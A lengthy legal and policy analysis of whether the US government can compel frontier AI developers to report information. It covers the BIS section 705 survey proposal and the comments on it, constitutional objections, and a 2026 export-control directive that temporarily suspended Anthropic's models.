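The commenters disagreed most about whether training compute was the right trigger. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called it a poor measure of risk because a model trained with a great deal of compute may be harmless and a smaller one may be dangerous. The centre wanted thresholds based on performance, and noted that the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, had already drafted guidelines for judging a model's risk by what it could do.

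MIRI accepted much of this criticism. Developers can improve a model after its main training run by fine-tuning it, giving it tools or letting it use more computing power to answer each question. MIRI also estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations in September 2024 would take about 10^25 in December 2026. MIRI still thought compute was the best measure available, and asked BIS to update the thresholds regularly. The advocacy group Encode took a similar view but wanted BIS to move away from or modify fixed compute thresholds as soon as possible. It warned that a model trained narrowly on biological data could be as dangerous as a much larger general one.

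The critics are right that compute is a poor guide to danger, but a performance threshold cannot trigger a report before a model exists. Performance tests are more useful afterwards, for deciding which models to examine more closely, and BIS could have used the answers to its questions about red-team results to do that.

#### Burden

Industry groups objected to the amount of work reporting would require. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) reported that its members thought the estimate of 333 hours a year was too low. A company would need input from staff who ran its computing infrastructure, built and tested its models, forecast customers' needs and handled its legal affairs. The Chamber asked for annual reports. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) and SIIA would have accepted one or two reports a year, and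 CCIA wanted 60 days to answer BIS's questions.

None of the three groups offered its own estimate of the hours. Even if BIS had underestimated them by a factor of ten, each company would have needed about 3,300 hours a year, the work of fewer than two full-time employees. That is a small cost for a company with a $3 billion cluster. Annual reports would also have defeated much of the rule's purpose, since a developer could plan, train and release a model between them.

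The groups had a stronger case where the rule was unclear. The Chamber and CCIA could not tell whether the owner of a cluster had to keep describing it every quarter after the first report. CCIA suggested that the owner just affirm that the cluster was still in operation, which would have saved work without withholding any new information from BIS. CCIA and SIIA also wanted a standard method for counting training compute, and recommended the principles that leading developers had agreed on through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

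The Center for Data Innovation worried about open-source projects, where contributors may work informally across borders and nobody clearly owns the weights. This problem is real but would rarely have arisen at these thresholds, because volunteers do not usually have 100,000 H100 chips, and a company or university that lent them the computing power could have filed the report.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a group that campaigns for smaller government, wanted BIS to withdraw the rule, partly because it considered the order a misuse of the Defense Production Act.

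#### Security of the data

BIS would have collected details that foreign spies would value highly, including where companies kept their most advanced models and how they protected them, so industry was alarmed that the rule relied on email. SIIA pointed out that emailing an encrypted attachment and its password separately offers little protection if an intruder can read the inbox. It suggested an isolated system with strict access controls, perhaps like the online portal CISA uses to collect companies' statements about the security of their software.

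The three industry groups also wanted the rule to state explicitly that responses were exempt from public records requests, although BIS had already promised to treat every response as confidential under section 705.

MIRI proposed sorting the information by sensitivity. Training methods, the location of weights and cybersecurity details would get the strictest protection. BIS could share the results of dangerous-capability tests with trusted agencies such as the AI Safety Institute, and apply lighter controls to general information that would do little harm if it leaked. A treaty declaration would need a similar system, because sending a list of training runs abroad would be much less risky for a government than sending the methods used in them.

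#### Requests for more reporting

Other commenters thought BIS was asking for too little. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a comment for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) asked that the first reports describe earlier training as well as current plans. Chaudhry also wanted companies to report unexpected dangerous capabilities within a week of finding them, and to include in their red-team reports the raw data, odd results that testers might otherwise discard, and anonymous details of the testers' expertise and financial ties. The raw data could matter a great deal because an average can hide a rare answer that would help someone make a biological weapon.

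Chaudhry also proposed ways to check what companies reported. Chipmakers would report large sales, data centre operators their chips, and developers the hardware they had used, so that BIS could look for undeclared computing power. A registry would track large collections of chips, much as the draft treaty would require. MIRI suggested that cloud companies also report customers who stayed below the threshold, in case a developer was splitting its work among several accounts.

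Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, asked for a protected channel for company employees to tell BIS about misleading reports, and for quarterly interviews with staff whom BIS would choose. It also asked for forecasts of when dangerous capabilities might appear, and for notice within five days of any sudden advance that posed an imminent security risk.

These proposals addressed the rule's greatest weakness, its reliance on developers to report honestly about themselves. Giving a false answer would have been a crime, but BIS would first have had to detect it. Interviews and chip records would have helped, but they would also have added to the burden that industry already objected to.

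### Revocation and what survived it

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS had not published a final rule when the administration changed 101 days later. On his first day in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked Executive Order 14110 and dozens of others. Three days later, he signed another order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new administration's policy.

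A final rule would have stayed in force after the revocation, but Congress might soon have canceled it under the Congressional Review Act. The Act lets Congress cancel recent regulations by simple majority if the President agrees, and Congress used it against several late Biden-era rules in 2025.

In September 2025, eight months after the revocation, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) still listed the proposed rule among BIS's final-stage rules. The entry was probably a leftover, since agencies often keep dormant projects on their agendas, and no final rule followed. To revive the project, BIS would probably have to publish a new proposal, because the old one cited the revoked order as part of its legal authority, relied on thresholds from that order and assumed that almost no existing model exceeded them.

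What happened to the survey answers is not public. Federal law restricts the destruction of government records, so BIS probably still has them. Section 705 makes them confidential, so they remained confidential after the revocation. They would be of little use for a declaration now, because they describe what companies were building and planning in early 2024.

BIS kept its power to collect information from AI companies after President Trump revoked President Biden's order. That power comes from section 705 and President Obama's 2012 delegation, which the 2024 proposal cited. Biden's order had directed the Secretary to use this existing power on AI companies and specified what to collect. The revocation ended that instruction, the definition of a dual-use foundation model and the interim thresholds, but left the 2012 delegation in place.

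As long as section 705 is in force, the Commerce Secretary could therefore send AI developers another compulsory survey without a new executive order, provided the White House did not object. BIS needed less than three months to prepare the first one and could probably produce a second faster by updating the same questionnaire.

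## Legal objections to compelled AI reporting and the replies

A developer that received a second survey could refuse to answer and argue in court that BIS had no authority to ask. No court appears to have ruled on that argument while the 2023 order was in force. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a July 2024 working paper by Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues for the Institute for Law & AI, reported that nobody had yet sued, and President Trump revoked the order six months later. Any forecast of how a court would rule therefore has to draw on cases about other subjects, including tariffs, salt and pesticides.

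### Whether the Defense Production Act covers AI reporting

The fullest argument that the Defense Production Act does not authorize the AI reporting requirements in the 2023 executive order comes from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, starts from the Act's declaration of policy, which directs departments to make sure that American industry can supply what defense requires. Presidents have mostly used the Act to obtain scarce goods, such as minerals, fuel and ventilators. Mehra accepts that section 705 gives the President wide discretion to demand information, but only to administer an Act meant to secure those supplies. AI was not in short supply in 2023, and the order required companies to provide information instead of goods. Mehra suspects that the answers would mainly have helped the government design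 future regulation.

This reading gives little weight to the sentence in section 705 on industry studies. A study of whether an industry can support the national defence looks partly for possible future shortages, so the lack of a current shortage is a weak objection. BIS wanted the answers partly to learn whether the government should increase the supply of models, which is the kind of action the Act's subsidies are meant to fund. Its Federal Register notice also cited a passage of the Act that links the international competitiveness of American industry to its ability to support defence.

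Mehra criticises the order for pursuing ethical development, content labels and protection from fraud and bias, which have little to do with defence. But those aims come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. The reporting section was narrower and targeted dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons.

Bullock and colleagues called the public objections to the order "legally dubious". Critics had argued that the Act concerns production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. But Section 705 does not require an emergency, and a duty to answer questions does not restrict what a company may build. The Commerce Department had also assessed the American AI industry in 1994, so the subject was not new to it.

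Bullock and colleagues were more troubled by the length of the duty, because the order required reports indefinitely and in peacetime rather than a single survey. They note that when Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". The remark does not bind a court, and it could even help BIS, since it suggests Bush believed the statute granted that power.

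Mehra would allow a demand for AI data only if it had a concrete "nexus" with defence capabilities, addressed specific threats and met tangible defence needs. The nexus test comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 case about an executive order on employers who replaced strikers. *Reich* is weaker support than Mehra suggests, because the court struck down the order for conflicting with federal labour law and did not decide whether its link to the procurement statute was close enough. A judge would still want to see some connection of this kind. Mehra also thinks courts would probably let President Trump require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Mehra therefore objects more to the reasons for the 2023 demand than to compulsory reporting itself.

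A court would probably consider BIS's questions one at a time. It would readily accept questions about how many companies can train frontier models, what chips they own, and how they protect models that the armed forces might come to depend on. It should also accept questions about tests of whether models can help with biological weapons, because the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security. BIS would find it harder to defend the 2024 proposal's request for "other information" about safety, or a survey sent mainly to fill in a treaty declaration.

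Congress could settle the dispute either way. The National Taxpayers Union, in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, wants Congress to define the Act's permitted uses more narrowly and to approve any new interpretation of it.

### *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine

For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, less than three months before BIS proposed its rule. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may consider the agency's view.

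When Congress deliberately leaves a choice to an agency, judges check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave sensible reasons. The *Loper Bright* opinion gives "appropriate" as an example of a word that leaves such flexibility, and section 705 covers information that is "necessary or appropriate" in the President's discretion. A court would therefore decide on its own whether a study of AI concerns the national defence, but it would probably give BIS a good deal of freedom over which questions to ask.

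The major questions doctrine is a greater threat to ambitious uses of old statutes. An agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of vague words. The Supreme Court used this reasoning to stop the Biden administration from cancelling $430 billion of student loans under a power to "waive or modify" loan programme rules. It also refused to read a workplace safety law as permission for a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people.

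In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a national security statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had relied on the Act's power to "regulate" importation to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country. The government had collected more than $200 billion from these tariffs, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

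Only three of the six justices in the majority, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. They refused to exempt emergency statutes from it, or to exempt tariffs on the ground that tariffs affect foreign affairs. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. The dissenters would have made an exception for foreign affairs. No majority therefore settled how the doctrine applies to national security statutes, and The Regulatory Review describes the doctrine as "more tenuous" after the ruling.

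In the part of the opinion that matters more for BIS, all six justices observed that the 1977 Act lists nine things the President may do to foreign transactions, and that tariffs are not among them. Section 705, by contrast, lists reports, records, inspections and testimony, so an agency that uses it to demand reports is exercising a power that Congress described. A President who tried to use section 705 to license or halt training runs would have a much weaker case, because the section does not mention either.

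Chief Justice Roberts also argued against the tariffs on the ground that no President had used the 1977 Act to impose any in half a century. Commerce has run compulsory surveys under section 705 for decades, which helps BIS's case, but a permanent quarterly report would be new.

Reporting would also cost far less than the sums in the Court's earlier cases. Even if it took ten times the 5,000 hours a year that BIS estimated, at $300 an hour the whole industry would spend $15 million a year. Mehra also worries about the cost of delayed products, but the proposed rule did not require companies to wait for approval before training or releasing a model. A challenger would do better to stress political significance, as Mehra does by citing the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024. Judges might see a reporting rule as the first step towards regulating AI, which Congress has mostly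 left alone. But they would still have to rule on the power BIS claimed in the proposed rule, which was to collect information.

Mehra argued in January 2025 that an order aimed at foreign threats would be safer from the doctrine, because the President has independent constitutional powers in foreign affairs. The tariff ruling weakens this argument but does not defeat it. Chief Justice Roberts stressed that the Constitution gives the power over peacetime tariffs to Congress alone, and left open how courts should treat other powers that affect foreign affairs.

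### Free speech and compelled disclosure

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak, and it covers companies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out the three tests courts use when a law requires a company to publish information.

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
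| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it; few laws pass |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws pass |

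Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses. That became less certain in 2018, when the Supreme Court, reasoning that abortion is a controversial subject, refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has since blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate hate speech and misinformation. Companies now have a reason to argue that even a technical disclosure is controversial.

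#### Rulings on AI and climate disclosure

The leading AI case concerns California's Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his opinion at length. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, and he chose the stricter *Central Hudson* test over *Zauderer*. He found that xAI had not shown it would probably win, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that it would.

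xAI argued its appeal on 18 November 2026, and the court had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates for free speech, filed a brief on California's side. It argued that laws promoting accurate information about commercial products deserve a more relaxed test.

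The same appeals court ruled on California's climate disclosure laws on 9 November. The state can require large companies to report the greenhouse gases they emit themselves and those from the energy they buy (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, Reuters, 2026). But the court found that two other requirements probably violate the First Amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). One would have required companies to report emissions from their suppliers and customers, and the other would have required them to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change.

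The number of operations in a training run and the number of chips in a data centre resemble a company's own emissions, because they are facts about its activity that it can measure. An essay on whether a model might endanger humanity looks more like the climate risk report. Red-team results fall somewhere between the two, because a score on a fixed test is a fact, but a company must use judgement to decide whether its model gives "meaningful" help to a terrorist.

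#### Reports that only the government sees

All three tests in the table come from cases about public statements, but BIS would keep the answers it receives confidential. Confidentiality helps the government's case because a company that files a confidential report does not have to tell its customers anything against its own interests. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's free speech objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Tax returns would also be unworkable if every factual question on them had to pass strict scrutiny.

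A reporting requirement can still violate the First Amendment if the reports are confidential. In 2021 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which later asked BIS to withdraw its AI rule, persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down California's demand for confidential lists of charities' major donors. The Court thought the demand would discourage people from supporting causes and noted that the state hardly used the lists. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a law that made online companies assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. California had argued that only the state would see the assessments, but the court held that the First Amendment still applied.

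The government also cannot rely on Judge Bernal's reasoning to defend a confidential AI reporting requirement. The judge treated training summaries as commercial speech because customers could use them, and no customer would see a report to BIS. The government would have to argue that a routine factual report to an agency needs only a modest justification, or that national security justifies the demand under a stricter test. It would probably win on questions about compute, chips and security measures, but it could lose on questions that made a company adopt the government's view of a disputed risk.

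A reporting requirement avoids a more serious First Amendment objection, that it is a prior restraint (a government ban on speech before it happens), because a developer that has filed a report is still free to publish its research. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that a system for classifying AI research as secret would be a classic prior restraint.

#### Executive Order 14365

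The Trump administration has raised a First Amendment objection to state AI reporting laws. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), told the Commerce Secretary to identify state laws that may violate the First Amendment by making AI developers "disclose or report information." It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

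The First Amendment limits the federal government as well as the states, so a developer that objected to a federal report would probably cite the order against the government. This would be of limited help in court, because the order does not declare every reporting duty unconstitutional, and its proposal for a federal standard depends on some being lawful. It could be more awkward for the Commerce Department, which would have to defend its own questions after criticising similar ones from the states.

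### Demands for records and visits to premises

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but it gives companies little protection against a demand for written information. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had required salt producers to report how they were obeying an earlier order about their business practices. The Supreme Court upheld the demand without requiring a warrant or any evidence of wrongdoing. It held that an agency may require information if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

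Regular reports can meet this test too. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court upheld a regulation requiring banks to report large cash transactions to the Treasury. A quarterly report on training runs above a stated number of operations would be at least as definite, though a demand for every document about AI safety that a company had ever produced might not be. In a 2015 case about hotel guest registers, the Court held that a company must also be able to ask a judge or another neutral official to review a demand before the government punishes it for refusing.

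Different rules apply when an agency wants to enter a building. Ferrol Barlow, who ran an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho, turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the inspector needed one, although the safety statute allowed inspections without mentioning warrants. A judge could issue the warrant without evidence that Barlow had broken the law if the agency had chosen his business under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

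BIS could adapt this to AI by inspecting every cluster above a certain size once a year, for example, or by choosing clusters at random. If an owner refused entry, BIS would apply to a judge for a warrant. The Supreme Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in a few industries with a long history of close regulation, namely liquor, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. AI has no such history, so a court would be unlikely to add it to the list soon. Getting a warrant would usually cause only a short delay, but a treaty that promised inspectors immediate access would have to allow for it.

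Corporations cannot claim the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination, so an AI company could not withhold a report on the ground that it revealed an illegal training run. An executive could still refuse to give testimony that might lead to their own prosecution.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. Trade secrets can count as property, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in a commentary on the xAI case. That rule comes from *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which a chemical company objected to the use and disclosure of test data it had given the Environmental Protection Agency in order to sell pesticides.

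The Supreme Court's ruling depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto filed its data. Between 1972 and 1978, the pesticide statute guaranteed it for material that companies marked as trade secrets. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee, so breaking it could be a taking. Monsanto had no good claim for data filed before 1972, when the statute gave no such guarantee, or after 1978, when companies had notice from the statute that the agency might use or disclose their data. The Court also refused to block the disclosures, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards.

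Section 705 promises confidentiality, so an AI developer that answered a BIS survey would be in much the same position as Monsanto between 1972 and 1978. If BIS later passed its answers to a treaty body with Chinese members, the developer could cite that promise and seek compensation. The government could reply that section 705 has always contained an exception for disclosures in the interest of the national defence. It could add that a secret keeps its value if the treaty body protects it. That reply would be fairly convincing for a total count of operations, which outsiders can often estimate anyway, but much less so for training code that a rival could copy.

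xAI made the property argument against California. In words that Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes, it called the training data law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gave competitors a roadmap. Judge Bernal was unconvinced and complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. A company that wants to win on this ground will have to identify a particular secret and show what disclosure would cost it, which is easier to do for code or chip layouts than for a general summary.

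The government's position also depends on what the company receives in return. Monsanto had accepted the later rules in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Court declined to treat the freedom to sell ordinary produce as a comparable government benefit. Developers could argue that they likewise don't need the government's permission to train a model. But raisins are not dangerous in the way pesticides are, and a court that took the risks of frontier models seriously might think the models were more like pesticides.

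### What a new statute would cure

A new statute could remove the objections about the Defense Production Act. If Congress ordered developers to report training runs above a stated size and named the agency that would receive the reports, a company could no longer argue that AI safety falls outside "national defense". Under *Loper Bright*, judges would follow the new text, and the major questions doctrine would pose little obstacle because it requires only clear authorisation. Congress could also require reports in peacetime and with no end date, and replace the confidentiality rule in section 705 with one that let named officials send certain data abroad.

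Objections based on the Bill of Rights would remain, because neither a statute nor a treaty can override it, but Congress could draft the law to avoid most of the problems they raise. It could require companies to report measurements and test results but not opinions about risk. It could let companies challenge a demand before any penalty applied, and require inspectors to obtain a warrant under a neutral plan if an owner refused entry. It could also tell companies, before they filed, which parts of a report other governments would see.

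The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have governments collect training code, and this would remain legally difficult even with such a warning. A leading developer could plausibly value its code at billions of dollars. If the code reached a competitor through the treaty body, a court might let the disclosure stand and order the United States to compensate the developer.

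## Export control law as a means of compulsion

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) already gives the Commerce Department compulsory powers that can apply to AI developers and have no expiry date. Under the Act, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. In June 2026 the department used the Act to make Anthropic withdraw two models within hours. Whether the same law could make a developer file a declaration depends largely on what counts as an export.

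### How the Export Control Reform Act works

The Act covers goods, software and technology, and "technology" means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive items. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination. The most advanced AI chips, for example, need a licence for China but usually not for Britain. BIS can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of who will receive it or how they will use it.

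If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, this legally counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". An Indian engineer in San Francisco may therefore need a licence to read a file that an American colleague can open freely. Permanent residents count as Americans for this purpose.

BIS can change its export rules much faster than most agencies can change theirs, because ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments. BIS invoked this exemption in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The Act also exempts BIS from the ordinary rules on court review of agency decisions. A company that sues has to show that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that they acted unreasonably.

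The quickest method is an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a named activity now needs a licence, effective immediately. Congress wrote this practice into the 2018 Act. Egan explains in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The government does not publish them, and they often precede a public rule. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that, unlike licence applications, the letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

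### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on voluntary testing. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

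Researchers at Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the administration learned of their report. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June.

News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's main terms. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for an individually validated licence, which approves a specific transaction, before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign person access to it. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for noncompliance.

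Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The possible fines help explain this decision. The Compute Law Blog gives the maximum civil penalty as $374,474 per violation. If Commerce had counted each foreign user's access as one violation, 10,000 such users would have exposed the company to fines of up to about $3.7 billion.

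#### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He did not explain what those users could do with them. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. David Sacks called the weakness grave and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

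Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence of only a narrow weakness, which exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that no developer can yet make a model's safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process with clear rules and a technical basis. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every older or rival model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report.

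If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from an attacker who could use another model. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but its claim is specific enough for other researchers to test. The government gave no comparable technical account.

Kessler told the House committee that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, and when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the company improved them and agreed that they were extremely strong. CAISI has not published an assessment that reconciles the two accounts.

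Its apparent role could make developers warier of voluntary testing. H.R. 9363, the Obernolte bill, would probably prevent Commerce from basing such an order on information that a developer shared voluntarily with CAISI.

### How Commerce eased the order

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Over the next two weeks the company trained a new filter that, by its own count, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often.

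On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5. He wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that certain "trusted partners" could have the model, according to Fortune (2026). Under the terms quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to share Mythos 5 with the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, or with their foreign employees or its own. The order still applied to everyone else, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

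Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security weaknesses, report malicious activity to the government, and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and prompt notice of serious weaknesses in their safeguards. Lutnick warned that the controls could return if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to Noqta.

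The government had therefore used an export order to obtain a promise of regular information from an AI developer. This duty is unusual because no regulation defines "malicious activity", no other developer has to report it on these terms, and the main penalty for not reporting is another letter. When Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they do not follow the route in the June executive order.

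### Weights, outputs and remote use

When the order's text was still secret, Egan thought ECRA was its most likely legal basis. Egan called the order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal framework was at least plausible, but argued that the legal answer depends on whether the government was controlling the models' weights, their outputs or their remote use.

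Model weights fit export control law best, because whoever holds them can run the model. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of some advanced models to the control list in January 2025. BIS never enforced the rule. It announced four months later that it would rescind the rule, and formally removed it in November 2026. Anthropic keeps its weights on its servers and does not give them to customers. A control on weights alone would therefore mainly have affected the company's foreign employees, some of whom it might have needed to fix the problem.

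A model's outputs are harder to classify. If a model writes instructions for building a controlled cyberweapon, those instructions may themselves be controlled technology, and sending them to a user abroad may be an export. That argument could support a control on particular answers, but it gives much weaker support to an order covering every answer, including help with a spreadsheet, unless the government can show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

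The order depended most on treating remote use as an export, which is legally doubtful. A remote user sends requests and receives replies but never sees the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In 2016 BIS also explained that the mere opportunity to obtain technology is not a "release". The deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

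Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this technique. This is the government's best argument, because the laboratory ends up with something close to what the export rules are meant to protect. But it justifies limits on suspicious mass querying better than it justifies a ban that stops a foreign nurse from asking one question. The exclusion of object code also suggests that access does not count as a release merely because laborious copying is possible.

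The provisions Lutnick cited add to the difficulty. One regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, concerns military intelligence users from a defined group of countries, but the order also covered people from Canada and Japan. Commerce could argue that users in friendly countries might pass on their access, but it would need some evidence that this was likely. Lutnick also cited a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Commerce whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in that section (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

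Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that using a model through the cloud is not a release. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. Anthropic complied from the start, so the government got what it wanted without having to defend its theory. A developer that received another such letter would have a good case against a ban on all foreign users, but while the case went on it would still have to obey the letter or risk prosecution.

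### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), that would resolve much of this question. It would let Commerce control a foreign person's access to an American item through a network connection, including the internet. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in April 2025, mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they cannot legally buy.

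The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate sent it to its Banking Committee. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced their own version the previous December (US Senate, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). As of mid-November 2026, the bill had still passed only the House (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). It will lapse with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate acts.

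Rozenshtein takes the House vote as a sign that existing export law does not cover remote use. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

BIS restricts rented computing by controlling the shipment of chips, which is plainly an export, without calling remote use an export. Under its interim final rule of 19 November 2026, anyone sending advanced chips to an overseas data centre needs a licence if the centre provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres and exporters must investigate who their customers are and who owns them.

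### What information the Act can extract

The simplest source of information is the licence application, in which an exporter has to identify the item, its recipient and its intended use. Officials can ask for more before they decide. BIS estimates that its standard form takes 29.7 minutes to complete, though an application for a frontier model would surely take much longer.

BIS can learn more by attaching conditions to licences. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), a company that wants to send certain AI chips to China must have an independent laboratory test every shipment, and the recipient must check its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Exporters must also give BIS lists of intended remote users in China, Russia and several other countries.

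The November rule also gives companies a strong reason to report. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts shipments to American-owned companies if the exporter files certain reports.

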